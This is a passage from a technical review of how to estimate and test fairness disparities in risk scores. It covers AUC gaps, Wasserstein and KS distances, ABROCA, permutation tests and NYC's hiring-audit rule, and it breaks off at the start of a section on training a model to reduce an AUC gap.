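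*Model-based metrics* (2021) warns that estimates for small subpopulations can be too variable to be informative. This can happen even in a large test set. If 5 percent of 10,000 borrowers belong to group B and 4 percent of them default, B has only 20 defaulters, and the precision of B's AUC depends mostly on that number.

### DeLong intervals

DeLong and colleagues proposed a method in 1988 that estimates the standard error from the scores themselves. For each positive, calculate the share of the group's negatives that this person outscores. For each negative, calculate the share of positives who score higher. Ties count half. If s₁² and s₀² are the sample variances of these two sets of shares, then

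SE² = s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀

and a 95 percent interval is the AUC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

In group A of the running example, three of the four positives outscore every negative, and the fourth outscores three of the four negatives. The positives' shares are therefore 1, 1, 1 and 0.75, and the negatives' shares are the same. The standard error is 0.088, and the interval runs from 0.76 to 1.11, although an AUC cannot exceed 1. For the cross-group AUC of A's positives against B's negatives, all the shares are 1, so the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. Four people per set are too few for this method, and it can also fail in larger samples when the AUC is close to 1.

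The two formulas usually agree well. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares them on 40 sets of molecules that a program had ranked by how well it predicted they would bind to a protein. The formulas' standard errors differed most for the two sets with the fewest positives, which had 8 and 16.

Analysts often use DeLong's method to compare two models on the same people. As *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains, the test then has to estimate how the two AUCs vary together. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the general rule:

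variance of the difference = variance of the first AUC + variance of the second − 2 × their covariance

Two groups' own AUCs are computed from different people, so for a fixed model and independently sampled people their covariance is zero, and the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. The same is true of the two cross-group AUCs, since one compares A⁺ with B⁻ and the other compares B⁺ with A⁻. The balanced versions need the covariance, because xAUC¹ compares both groups' positives with the same negatives, and xAUC⁰ compares both groups' negatives with the same positives.

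### Why distances are biased upward

Sampling errors in a signed difference, such as group A's AUC minus group B's, cancel on average. An absolute difference cannot fall below zero, so if the true gap is zero, any sampling error makes the estimate too large. For two groups that both have a true AUC of 0.75, with 50 positives and 50 negatives sampled from each, the signed gap averages zero over many samples but the absolute gap averages 0.055.

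Distances between distributions have the same bias, and for the Wasserstein distance it is possible to work out how large it is. Draw n people for each group from the same continuous distribution, and replace each score with its rank in that distribution, from 0 to 1. At any rank u, the share of a sample at or below u has mean u and variance u(1 − u)/n. The gap between the two samples' shares therefore has mean zero and variance 2u(1 − u)/n. In a reasonably large sample it is close to normal, and the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero averages √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected gap at rank u is thus about

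√(2/π) × √(2/n) × √(u(1 − u))

The Wasserstein distance is the average gap over all u. The curve √(u(1 − u)) is a half circle of radius ½, so the area under it is π/8, and

expected distance ≈ √(2/π) × √(2/n) × π/8 ≈ 0.313 × √(2/n)

For two samples of 100, the expected distance is 0.044. An auditor would find an average gap in acceptance rates of about 4 percentage points where none exists. Each group would need about 2,000 people to bring the expected distance down to 0.01. When the groups differ in size, 1/n_A + 1/n_B replaces 2/n, so 1,000 people in A and 20 in B give an expected distance of 0.071.

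The KS distance is larger because it is the gap at the worst threshold. For two samples of 100 from the same continuous distribution, it averages about 0.12 and exceeds about 0.19 in 5 percent of cases, so 0.19 is the critical value for a test at the 5 percent level. For other sample sizes, the critical value is about 1.36 × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B).

If one group has a large advantage at most thresholds, the Wasserstein distance is nearly unbiased, because sampling errors change the size of the gap but rarely its direction. The KS distance still has some upward bias in this case, because the maximum tends to occur where chance has added to the gap. The bias also affects comparisons over time. A company that audits 2,000 people one year and 200 the next will probably report a larger distance in the second year even if nothing has changed.

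A large estimated disparity may not be statistically significant. In the German credit data, Becker and colleagues measured the calibration disparity between men and women, which is the average absolute difference in repayment rates between men and women with similar scores. It was 0.291 but not statistically significant (p = 0.35), whereas the rank-based distance between male and female good borrowers was significant at only 0.083 (p = 0.04).

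The test set had only 300 people, so the calibration measure's 50 bins held an average of six each. If a bin holds two women and four men, and each person has a 70 percent chance of repaying, the women's and men's repayment rates will differ by 0.31 on average through chance alone. In the much larger Adult data, a calibration disparity of only 0.052 was significant at the 1 percent level.

The p-value of 0.04 is not strong evidence either. Becker and colleagues report six p-values for the rank-based measures on the German data, three for each of two models, and this is the smallest. If there were no disparities and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be about 26 percent.

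### How much data ABROCA needs

ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, is also biased upward. Borchers and Baker simulated two equally large groups, each half positive, with identical true ROC curves and an AUC of 0.8. The true ABROCA was therefore zero, but the median estimate was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 cases, 97.5 percent of the estimates were above about 0.03.

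Most of this comes from sampling error in the AUCs. With 100 cases, each of the four sets has about 25 people, and the Hanley-McNeil formula implies a median absolute AUC gap of about 0.06. ABROCA is higher still because sample curves can differ even when their areas match. The values were also skewed towards the high end, more so when one group or one label made up 90 percent of the data.

In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers tried to fit standard distributions to ABROCA's chance variation. None fitted well, so he tested significance by shuffling the group labels. He then estimated the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80 percent.

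With 1,000 balanced test cases, the test reached 80 percent power only when the groups' true AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. For a difference of 0.05, even 2,000 cases were too few. When either the groups or the labels were split 90 to 10, 2,000 cases were too few even for a difference of 0.1. If both are split 90 to 10, the smallest of the four combinations of group and label has only about 20 of the 2,000 people.

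A different test would not solve the problem of low power. According to the Hanley-McNeil formula, a direct comparison of AUCs of 0.80 and 0.75 has about 67 percent power with 2,000 balanced cases and would need about 2,700 to reach 80 percent. Borchers also simulated only groups whose ROC curves differ because their AUCs differ, so the results do not show how well the test detects curves that cross, the case ABROCA was designed for.

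### The permutation test, step by step

A permutation test finds out how large a measure would be by chance by reassigning people to groups at random. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the measure for the real groups.
2. Shuffle the group labels, so that each group keeps its size but its members are random. Everyone keeps their own score and true label.
3. Calculate the measure again for the shuffled groups.
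4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, for example 1,000.
5. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one. Becker and colleagues, like many analysts, count the real data as one more shuffle, so that the p-value is never zero.

In the running example, the Wasserstein distance between A's and B's positives is 25 points. There are 70 ways to divide the eight positives into two groups of four, few enough to check them all. Four of them give a distance of 25 points or more, so the p-value is 4/70, or 0.057. With four people in each set, a gap of 25 points on a 100-point scale is not quite significant at the 0.05 level.

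A confidence interval from the bootstrap, which resamples people with replacement, is a poor substitute for this test. Resampled distances are almost always above zero, so the usual interval will exclude zero even when the groups have the same distribution.

### What shuffling tests

Shuffling everyone's group label tests whether scores and true labels have the same joint distribution in both groups. If the measure compares all of A's scores with all of B's and ignores true labels, this is a test of independence. It can be the wrong test for measures that use true labels, because the joint distributions can differ even when separation holds, as they do if 75 percent of A and 25 percent of B repay.

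To test separation, an analyst should shuffle group labels separately among the positives and among the negatives, so that each group keeps its own numbers of positives and negatives. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) points out that this version stays exact when the groups differ in their share of positives. That is, if separation holds, a test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time, even in small samples.

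Equal AUCs are a weaker condition than equal distributions, and shuffling does not directly test whether AUCs are equal. Suppose the running example described two large populations. Each group's AUC would be 0.9375, so the within-group gap would be zero. But a shuffled group mixes members of A and B, and its AUC would be about 0.859. AUCs around 0.86 vary more between samples than AUCs around 0.94, so the shuffled gaps would be too spread out and the test would miss some real differences.

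Shuffling can also produce too many false alarms. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated a classifier that missed 10 percent of the positives in each of two groups, A and B, of 200 people each. About 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B were positive. A permutation test at the 5 percent level wrongly found a difference in the miss rates in 12.2 percent of 10,000 simulations.

Shuffling everyone changes the number of positives in each group from about 160 and 40 to about 100 each, which makes the difference in miss rates look more precise than it is. The standard deviation of the shuffled differences is 80 percent of the true one, which implies a false alarm rate of about 12 percent. Shuffling within each label would have prevented this by keeping the original counts.

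As a more general remedy, DiCiccio and colleagues recommend dividing the difference by its estimated standard error, both in the real data and in each shuffle. Statisticians call this studentising. For an AUC gap, DeLong's method can supply the standard error. In large samples, the real and shuffled ratios follow the same standard normal distribution whenever the AUCs are equal, even if the groups' score distributions differ. In the simulation, studentising reduced the false alarm rate to 4.9 percent, while a simple bootstrap test had a rate of 10.8 percent.

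If the standard error has no formula, a bootstrap can estimate it, but bootstrapping every shuffle is slow. 1,000 shuffles with 1,000 bootstrap samples each would require about a million calculations of the measure. At LinkedIn, DiCiccio and colleagues bootstrapped only the real data and used the standard deviation of the shuffled differences as the standard error for every shuffle. This takes about 2,000 calculations and gave nearly the same estimates.

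Distances between distributions avoid this difficulty because a true distance of zero means that the distributions are equal, which is the hypothesis that shuffling tests. But ABROCA can be zero even when the groups' scores differ, as in the running example, so a significant result from shuffling does not by itself prove that the ROC curves differ.

### Distribution functions and densities

Measures based on distribution functions need less data than measures based on densities. Han and colleagues proved this for ABCC, the Wasserstein distance for scores between 0 and 1, and ABPC, the area between two density curves. They show that with N people, the expected squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/N when ABCC is estimated from the sample's own distribution functions. The corresponding rate for ABPC, estimated with kernel densities, is N to the power −4/5.

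With 100 times as much data, the squared error would fall by a factor of 100 for ABCC and about 40 for ABPC. Halving the typical error would take four times as many people for ABCC and about 5.7 times as many for ABPC. ABPC's slower rate also assumes smooth true densities and a bandwidth that narrows at a suitable pace as the sample grows.

In simulations by Han and colleagues, ABCC had the smallest relative error at every sample size they tried. ABPC came next, and mutual information, which measures how much a score reveals about group membership, had the largest error. The size of the smaller group limits the precision of both ABCC and ABPC, so here too the total number of people can make the estimates look more precise than they are.

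### Tied scores

A model that gives only ten different scores, as COMPAS does, produces many ties. A tied pair counts as half in an AUC, which makes the result of a single pair less variable, and the Hanley-McNeil approximation ignores this. DeLong's method handles ties, but *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (2024) shows that it can be biased in small samples. For an AUC of 0.75 and 50 people with each label, the paper's formula implies that DeLong's variance estimate is too large by at most 0.000075, or about 3 percent. The paper offers an unbiased estimator, as does *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025), which also shows that the AUC remains approximately normal in large samples with ties.

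The usual critical values for the KS distance assume continuous scores. If the scores take only ten distinct values, the two distribution functions can differ at only nine of them, so large distances arise by chance less often and the standard test rejects too rarely. A permutation test corrects for this because shuffling the group labels preserves the ties in the pooled scores.

### Many groups

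The expected gap between the largest and smallest estimated AUCs grows with the number of groups, even when the model is equally accurate for all of them. If every group has a true AUC of 0.75 and a sample of 50 positives and 50 negatives, the expected gap is 0.055 for two groups, 0.124 for six and 0.150 for ten. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.1 would rarely flag the model with two groups but would usually flag it with six.

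LinkedIn has a rule of this kind for false positives, which flags a model when the largest group rate exceeds the smallest by more than a set tolerance. Osoba and colleagues add a check for chance, which requires the groups' bootstrap confidence intervals to overlap. If two equally large groups have the same true rate, their 95 percent intervals would fail to overlap only about 0.6 percent of the time. With six such groups, any of 15 pairs could fail, and the false alarm rate rises to about 6 percent. A permutation test can account for the number of groups if the analyst shuffles people among all of them and records the gap between the largest and smallest rates each time.

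Han and colleagues instead average the distance over all pairs of groups. This average does not grow with the number of groups in the same way, but it can stay small even when one group is treated badly, if the many other groups are treated alike.

### Missing labels

A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so measures that need true labels cover only the people it accepted. In the running example, a lender with a threshold of 50 would observe the outcomes of five people in A and two in B. A's AUC would be 0.75 instead of 0.9375. B's AUC would be undefined, because the lender rejected all of B's defaulters. The Wasserstein distance between the two groups' good borrowers would be 15 points instead of 25.

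Statisticians call missing data ignorable when, roughly, the recorded information accounts for which values are missing. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) covers AUCs in this situation. One common approach gives more weight to labelled people who resemble those without labels. That fails when a lender rejects everyone below a threshold, since no one below it has a label. The lender could approve a small random sample of these applicants to obtain some labels. Tests of independence don't need labels, so they can still use every applicant.

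### Uncertain or encrypted group membership

Many companies do not know which groups their users belong to. About 6 percent of LinkedIn's American members have told the company their race or ethnicity. For the others, Osoba and colleagues estimate the probability of each of six categories from a person's surname and location. Each person counts towards every group in proportion to their probability of belonging to it. In an AUC, the weight of a pair is the product of the two people's probabilities of belonging to the group.

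LinkedIn's planned AUC check keeps the race estimates separate from the model's results. One team holds the race probabilities, and another holds the scores and true labels. The second team draws pairs of one positive and one negative, records which person scores higher and encrypts the answers. The first team multiplies the encrypted answers by the pairs' weights and adds up the products without being able to read them. The second team then decrypts only the totals. In a test of a related ranking measure, the encrypted calculation came within 0.0003 of the correct values.

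Uncertainty about membership is a bigger problem than encryption. Osoba and colleagues warn that vague probabilities shrink measured disparities towards zero. Suppose A and B are equally large, half of all people have an 80 percent probability of belonging to A and the other half have a 20 percent probability, and these probabilities are accurate. If scores and labels depend on a person's real group but not on the estimated probability, the weighted average for A gives 68 percent of the weight to A's true average and 32 percent to B's. A true gap of 10 points between the averages would appear as 3.6 points.

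Within-group AUC gaps shrink by the same factor if the groups have equal shares of positives. The AUCs themselves also change, because about 44 percent of the weight falls on pairs whose members really belong to different groups, so each estimate mixes within-group and cross-group accuracy. In the running example, both groups' estimated AUCs would be about 0.87 instead of 0.9375.

Collecting more data does not remove this distortion. LinkedIn's bootstrap intervals do not reflect it, because they cover only sampling error and are computed as if the membership probabilities were correct. LinkedIn's encrypted audits of two ranking systems found no statistically significant racial disparities, but the true disparities could be larger than the measured ones.

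### Requirements of each measure

| Measure | Are true labels needed? | Set that limits precision | Bias when the true gap is zero | Available test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-group AUC gap | Yes | Smallest of A⁺, A⁻, B⁺ and B⁻ | None if signed, upward if absolute | DeLong, or a studentised permutation test |
| xAUC disparity | Yes | Smallest of the four sets | None if signed, upward if absolute | DeLong, adding the two variances |
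| AEG | Yes | Smaller of the two sets with the same label | None if signed, upward if absolute | DeLong, comparing the AUC with one half |
| ABROCA | Yes | Smallest of the four sets | Upward, and skewed | Permutation within each label, which tests separation |
| Wasserstein distance, ordinary or rank-based | Only for separation | Smaller of the two sets compared | Upward | Permutation, within each label for separation |
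| KS distance | Only for separation | Smaller of the two sets compared | Upward | KS critical values, or permutation if scores tie |
| Total variation and ABPC | Only for separation | Smaller of the two sets compared | Upward, by an amount that depends on the bins or bandwidth | Permutation with the same bins or bandwidth |
| Calibration disparity | Yes | Bins with few members of one group | Upward, more so with narrow bins | Permutation among people with similar scores |
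| Largest-minus-smallest AUC gap | Yes | Smallest set in any group | Upward, more so with more groups | Permutation across all groups within each label, which tests separation |

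## What a gap means when the groups differ in risk

Even with unlimited data, an auditor would still have to work out why a gap exists. The model may make worse errors about one group, or the groups may differ in how likely their members are to repay. To see how the measures respond to real differences alone, suppose the model makes no errors, so each person's score equals their chance of repaying given everything the lender can observe. This score is calibrated within groups, and any gap comes from differences in risk between the groups.

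### Two scores that equal the true risk

In the first case, half of group A's members have a 0.1 chance of repaying and half have a 0.9 chance. In group B, half have a 0.4 chance and half have a 0.6 chance. Both groups have a base rate (share of positives) of 0.5.

Of every 100 people in A, 45 of the 50 who score 0.9 repay, and so do 5 of the 50 who score 0.1. So 90 percent of A's positives score 0.9 and 10 percent score 0.1, and for A's negatives the shares are reversed. By the same reasoning, 60 percent of B's positives score 0.6 and 40 percent score 0.4, again with the shares reversed for negatives. With ties counting half,

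AUC of A = 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

AUC of B = 0.6 × 0.6 + ½ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.60

A positive from group A outscores a negative from group B whenever the positive scores 0.9, which happens with probability 0.9. A positive from group B outscores a negative from group A whenever the negative scores 0.1, which also happens with probability 0.9. The xAUC disparity is therefore zero.

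The Wasserstein distance among positives is the area between two CDFs. The gap between them is 0.1 from 0.1 to 0.4, 0.3 from 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.9 from 0.6 to 0.9:

W₁(A⁺, B⁺) = 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.36

In the second case, everyone in A has a 0.6 chance of repaying and everyone in B has a 0.4 chance. Everyone within a group has the same score, so both within-group AUCs are 0.5. Every member of A outscores every member of B, so one cross-group AUC is 1 and the other is 0. Any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 accepts all of A and none of B, so the KS distance is 1 even though the scores are only 0.2 apart.

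| Measure | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates of A and B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Within-group AUCs of A and B | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| xAUC disparity | 0 | 1 |
| AEG among positives | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance, everyone | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance, positives | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| KS distance, everyone | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first case, the AUC gap of 0.30 arises only because A's risks are more spread out than B's. No score based on the same information could rank B's members better.

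The gap can still be harmful, because the lender may know less about B. Suppose B's members really had the same chances of repaying as A's, 0.1 and 0.9, but the lender's data placed each of them in the right half only 62.5 percent of the time. Those placed in the upper half would then repay at a rate of 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6, and those in the lower half at a rate of 0.4. B's calibrated scores would be 0.6 and 0.4, as in the first case, and every measure in the table would be the same. Better data would help B here, but not if its members' true chances of repaying were 0.4 and 0.6. An auditor cannot tell from the scores and outcomes which of the two cases is true.

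In the second case, the xAUC disparity is 1, the largest possible value, since no good borrower from B ever ranks above a defaulter from A. Even so, ranking A's members first is the best a lender can do with this information. The disparity would still be 1 if the chances were 0.501 and 0.499, although the Wasserstein distance would fall to 0.002. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when base rates differ, treating the disparity as a wrong involves an assumption. The assumption is that a random good borrower from each group should face the same risk of being misranked, however common good borrowers are in that group. People can reasonably hold that view, but the measure does not show that it is correct.

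### Calibration forces a distance when base rates differ

In the second case, the Wasserstein distance between everyone in A and everyone in B equals the difference in base rates, 0.6 − 0.4. For a calibrated score between 0 and 1, the distance is always at least that difference.

To prove this, write π_A and π_B for the base rates. Among members of A who score s, a share s repay. Averaging over all of A's scores gives the average score on one side and the overall share who repay on the other, so the mean of A is π_A. In the same way, the mean of B is π_B. The Wasserstein distance is at least the difference in means, so

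W₁(A, B) ≥ |π_A − π_B|.

The proof uses only the groups' average scores. If each average is within 0.02 of its group's base rate, the distance can fall at most 0.04 below the bound. The KS distance has the same lower bound, because the largest gap in acceptance rates is at least as large as the average gap. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, any calibrated score has some threshold at which acceptance rates differ by at least 20 percentage points.

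The overall distance does not indicate how accurate a score is. A score that gave everyone their group's base rate would not distinguish between members of the same group, while a score that gave 1 to everyone who repays and 0 to everyone who defaults would predict every outcome perfectly. Both would have a distance equal to the bound.

If a regulator required an overall distance of zero, both groups would need the same average score. With repayment rates of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, that average would be off by at least 0.1 for at least one group. The lender would have to understate A's chances of repaying, overstate B's, or both.

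### Why calibration and separation conflict

Comparing only people with the same label does not avoid the problem. As Pollanen (2026) recounts in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, a classifier cannot have both equal predictive values and equal error rates across groups. Kleinberg and colleagues showed related trade-offs among several definitions of fairness.

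For scores, the conflict follows from averages. Let m₁ be the average score of a group's positives and m₀ that of its negatives. If the group has base rate π and the score is calibrated, then

π m₁ + (1 − π) m₀ = π, or equivalently π (1 − m₁) = (1 − π) m₀.

Separation would give both groups the same m₁ and m₀. But for fixed m₁ and m₀, only one base rate solves the equation, unless m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0. A score can therefore satisfy both calibration and separation only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts every outcome perfectly. Equal base rates make this possible but do not guarantee it. In the first case above, for example, the distance among positives is 0.36 even though the base rates are equal.

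The same averages show how large the violation has to be. Suppose A has the higher base rate, and let d be the difference between the average scores of B's positives and B's negatives. A's average score is π_A. If B's positives and negatives were mixed in A's proportions, their average would be π_B + (π_A − π_B) d. Subtracting one from the other gives

π_A × (gap in means among positives) + (1 − π_A) × (gap in means among negatives) = (π_A − π_B)(1 − d).

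At least one of the two separation distances must equal or exceed the right-hand side. If the base rates are 0.6 and 0.4, and B's good borrowers score 0.3 higher on average than its defaulters (d = 0.3), the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A more informative score has a larger d, which lowers this minimum.

One of the two distances can still be zero. Suppose everyone has either a 0.8 chance of repaying or none, and the first type makes up 75 percent of A and 50 percent of B. If scores equal these chances, everyone who repays scores 0.8, so the distance among positives is zero. The distance among negatives is 0.17, because a larger share of A's defaulters had a 0.8 chance of repaying. Calibration is therefore compatible here with requiring only equal true positive rates, but not with requiring both separation distances to be zero.

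### The dispute over AUC in high-stakes scoring

Within-group AUCs do not conflict with calibration in this way. In the second case, the AUCs are equal even though the base rates differ. Whether AUC should be central to evaluating risk scores is a separate dispute.

In *The Misuse of AUC* (2023), Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues criticized how courts, schools and other institutions rely on AUC. Their best argument is that AUC can hide a policy choice. Some thresholds matter more than others, and an agency that picks the model with the highest AUC has avoided deciding which errors it most wants to prevent. They also argue that AUC ignores calibration and does little to stop a model from working well for one group and badly for another.

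*Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on risk assessment in criminal justice, had already pointed out that AUC does not measure calibration. A model that halved everyone's predicted risk would keep the same AUC. The paper also cites a standard that treats an AUC of 0.70 as adequate. In the first case above, the score would meet that standard in group A but not in group B, even though it equals the true risk in both.

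Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024) replied in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics: AUC Is Not the Problem*. Their best argument is that any single measure has most of these faults when used alone. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, also ignores calibration and gaps between groups, yet the 2023 paper counts AUC's disagreement with accuracy as evidence against AUC. Accuracy is a poor standard when an outcome is rare. If 3 percent of defendants commit a violent offence, a model that predicts no violent offences is 97 percent accurate but useless.

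Baker and colleagues also defend evaluating models at more than one threshold. Data change after a model goes into use, so a model that does well over a range of thresholds is safer than one that does well at a single threshold. Partial AUC can restrict the comparison to the plausible range. They are wrong to claim that accuracy has no simple formula for a confidence interval, because accuracy is a proportion and there are several such formulas for proportions.

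The reply successfully defends AUC as one measure among several, but it does not show that equal AUCs are evidence of fairness. Baker and colleagues accept that validating a model on AUC does little to prevent gaps between groups, and they reject any universal cut-off for an adequate AUC. In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) cite AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools and add that very few validation studies report calibration.

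### Rare outcomes and the meaning of a flag

Pollanen adds a reason why a respectable AUC can mislead a judge. American pretrial tools label some defendants "high risk" for violence, which here corresponds to a score below a threshold. A judge wants to know how often that label is right, a share known as its predictive value. If r is the share of all defendants who are rearrested for a violent felony before trial, the odds that a flag is right are

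LR × r / (1 − r),

where LR, the likelihood ratio, is the rate at which the tool flags people who go on to be rearrested divided by the rate at which it flags everyone else.

Violent rearrest before trial is rare, at 2 to 5 percent in most American jurisdictions. At 3 percent, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 32 for half of the flags to be right. Pollanen estimates that current tools reach 2 to 6, which implies that only 6 to 16 percent of their flags are right. Rescaling the scores would not raise these percentages, because an increasing transformation leaves the likelihood ratio at each equivalent threshold unchanged. The benchmark of one half is based on an analogy with the legal standard "more likely than not". A 16 percent risk may justify some precautions, but a judge may take "high risk" to mean something much higher.

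By the same formula, a flag can be right more often in one group than in the other even when separation holds exactly. Suppose the base rate of violent rearrest is 2 percent in A and 5 percent in B, and all the AUC-based differences and both separation distances are zero because separation holds. If the flag's likelihood ratio is 6, 11 percent of flagged people in A are rearrested for a violent offense, compared with 24 percent in B. The judge sees the same label for both groups, although the risk for a flagged person in A is less than half that in B.

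### When the labels are wrong or missing

So far the labels have recorded what people did. In criminal justice they usually record an arrest or a conviction, which also depends on the police and the courts.

Suppose that A and B each have 100 members, of whom 60 stay out of trouble and 40 reoffend. The police arrest 20 of A's reoffenders and 30 of B's. A score of 1 for everyone who stays out of trouble and 0 for everyone who reoffends would be perfect, and would treat the two groups identically. But an auditor who uses arrest records would count the uncaught reoffenders as positives:

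| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded positives who score 1 | 60 of 80 | 60 of 70 |
| True positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.929 |

The score would appear to favour B, the more heavily policed group, and to rank its members more accurately. The distance between the groups' recorded positives would be 0.11 instead of zero.

Fitting the score to the records would make matters worse. Half of A's reoffenders have no arrest on record, compared with a quarter of B's, so a score calibrated to the records would give A's reoffenders 0.5 and B's 0.25. It would pass a calibration check while treating the same conduct differently in the two groups. Its overall Wasserstein distance would be 0.1, equal to the difference between the recorded base rates, 0.8 and 0.7. The bound from calibration therefore applies to recorded base rates, and meeting it does not show that the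 groups behave differently.

Policing can also distort the inputs. Pollanen models tools that count items such as prior arrests, and assumes that people who would not reoffend collect more of these items in a heavily policed group. If the groups have equal base rates, the tool then raises more false alarms in the heavily policed group, and a smaller share of its flags there are correct. In an example with parameters chosen for illustration, that share differs between the groups by a factor of six. Biased labels could hide this disparity, which accurate labels would reveal.

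Missing labels can also hide a real difference. In the first case above, a lender with a threshold of 0.5 would have outcomes only for the people it accepted, who are the members of A with a score of 0.9 and the members of B with a score of 0.6. Because everyone accepted from the same group would have the same score, both AUCs would be 0.5, and the measured gap would be zero instead of the true 0.30.

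Human discretion makes the selection harder to correct for. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges see things that are missing from a model's data, such as signs of remorse, and that validation studies often neglect how outcomes come to be observed. Suppose that in both groups, half of the people who score 0.5 would repay a loan. A loan officer accepts all of those in A, but interviews those in B and accepts the half who seem more likely to repay, and 70 percent of them do. The records would show repayment rates of 50 percent in A and 70 percent in B at the same score. The score would seem to underestimate repayment in B, although it is calibrated in both groups.

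Comparing all of A's scores with all of B's avoids these problems because it needs no labels, but it cannot separate model error from a real difference in risk. If everyone in both groups had a 0.5 chance of repaying, and the model wrongly gave A's members 0.6 and B's 0.4, the distances between the groups' scores would be the same as in the second case, where those scores were correct. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs trustworthy outcome data or outside evidence about the groups' risks.

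### New York City's rule for hiring scores

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring and promotion. The city's rule uses no labels. For tools that give candidates a score, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York tells the auditor to find the median score of the full sample and to calculate each group's "scoring rate". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this as the share of the group that scores above the median. Each group's impact ratio is then

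impact ratio = scoring rate of the group / scoring rate of the highest-scoring group.

The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In the city's example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3 percent of the men score above the median, compared with 44.7 percent of the women. The women's impact ratio is therefore 0.82. In the running example of 16 borrowers, the median is 47.5. Six of A's eight members and two of B's eight score above it, so B's impact ratio is 0.33.

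The rule turns scores into yes-or-no decisions at one threshold, the sample median, so it tests independence only at that point. The two true-risk cases show its limits. If the groups are equally large, half of each scores above 0.5 in the first case, so the impact ratio is 1. But an employer who interviewed only the top quarter of applicants would interview nobody from B. In the second case, B's ratio is 0, and it would still be 0 if the groups' scores were 0.501 and 0.499. If A were slightly larger than B, the median would equal A's score, so nobody would score above it and the ratio would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

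The main published criticism is in *Local Law 144*, which Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) at the company Holistic AI wrote while the rule was still a proposal. An earlier draft of the rule had compared average scores, and they argue that neither the average nor the median can reliably detect bias. In one of their examples, two groups have normally distributed scores centred on 50. The impact ratio stays at 1 no matter how much more spread out one group's scores are, even though high thresholds favour that group and low thresholds favour the other. Holistic AI also warned the city that scores with two peaks could make the measure misleading, in a public comment listed on the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The city kept the median in the final rule.

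Filippi and colleagues also tested the measure on 77,460 candidates whom a recruitment company had scored with ten models. The company's real threshold was 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers looked for impact ratios below 0.8, the "four-fifths" benchmark that American regulators use for hiring decisions. In four of the 20 combinations of model and attribute (sex or ethnicity), the ratio was below 0.8 at either the median or the real threshold, but not both. In three of the four, it was below 0.8 only at the real threshold. For candidates of two or more races, for example, one model's ratio was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the real threshold. Another of the three was marginal, at 0.800 and 0.786. In the fourth, the ratio was below 0.8 only at the median, with 0.799 against 0.91 at the real threshold.

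Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements that cover every possible acceptance rate: the average impact ratio and the share of acceptance rates at which the ratio is at least 0.8. With 0.8 as the pass mark for both, the average detects only one of the three cases that the median missed. The share detects all three but repeats the median's false alarm. Filippi and colleagues say that when the real threshold is known, auditing the decisions made there is better.

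Another criticism is that audits can pool different jobs. The city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), allows an audit to combine data from several employers, even if they used the tool to fill different types of position. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) instead examines impact ratios for each of 1,746 positions. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that 26 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of Asian applicants had applied to positions where the system failed the four-fifths test for their group. Pooled figures can hide these failures, because a tool that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs may look balanced overall. Replacing the median with a distance would not fix this if the auditor still pooled the positions.

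The rule sets no pass mark. The city's guidance states that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Enforcement began in July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement in December 2025 and found it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

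## What happens when a model is trained or adjusted to reduce a measure

In the running example, adding 25 points to every score in B would remove every disparity, because the groups differ only by a shift. Real groups usually differ in other ways too, and a change that reduces one measure can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

### Penalising an AUC gap during training

Training software adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that improves some objective. AUC is hard to use as an objective because a small change in the scores usually reorders no pairs. The AUC then stays the same and gives the software no direction to follow. In 2020, Vogel and colleagues dealt with this by replacing the count for each pair, 0 or 1, with a smooth function of d, the positive's score minus the negative's:

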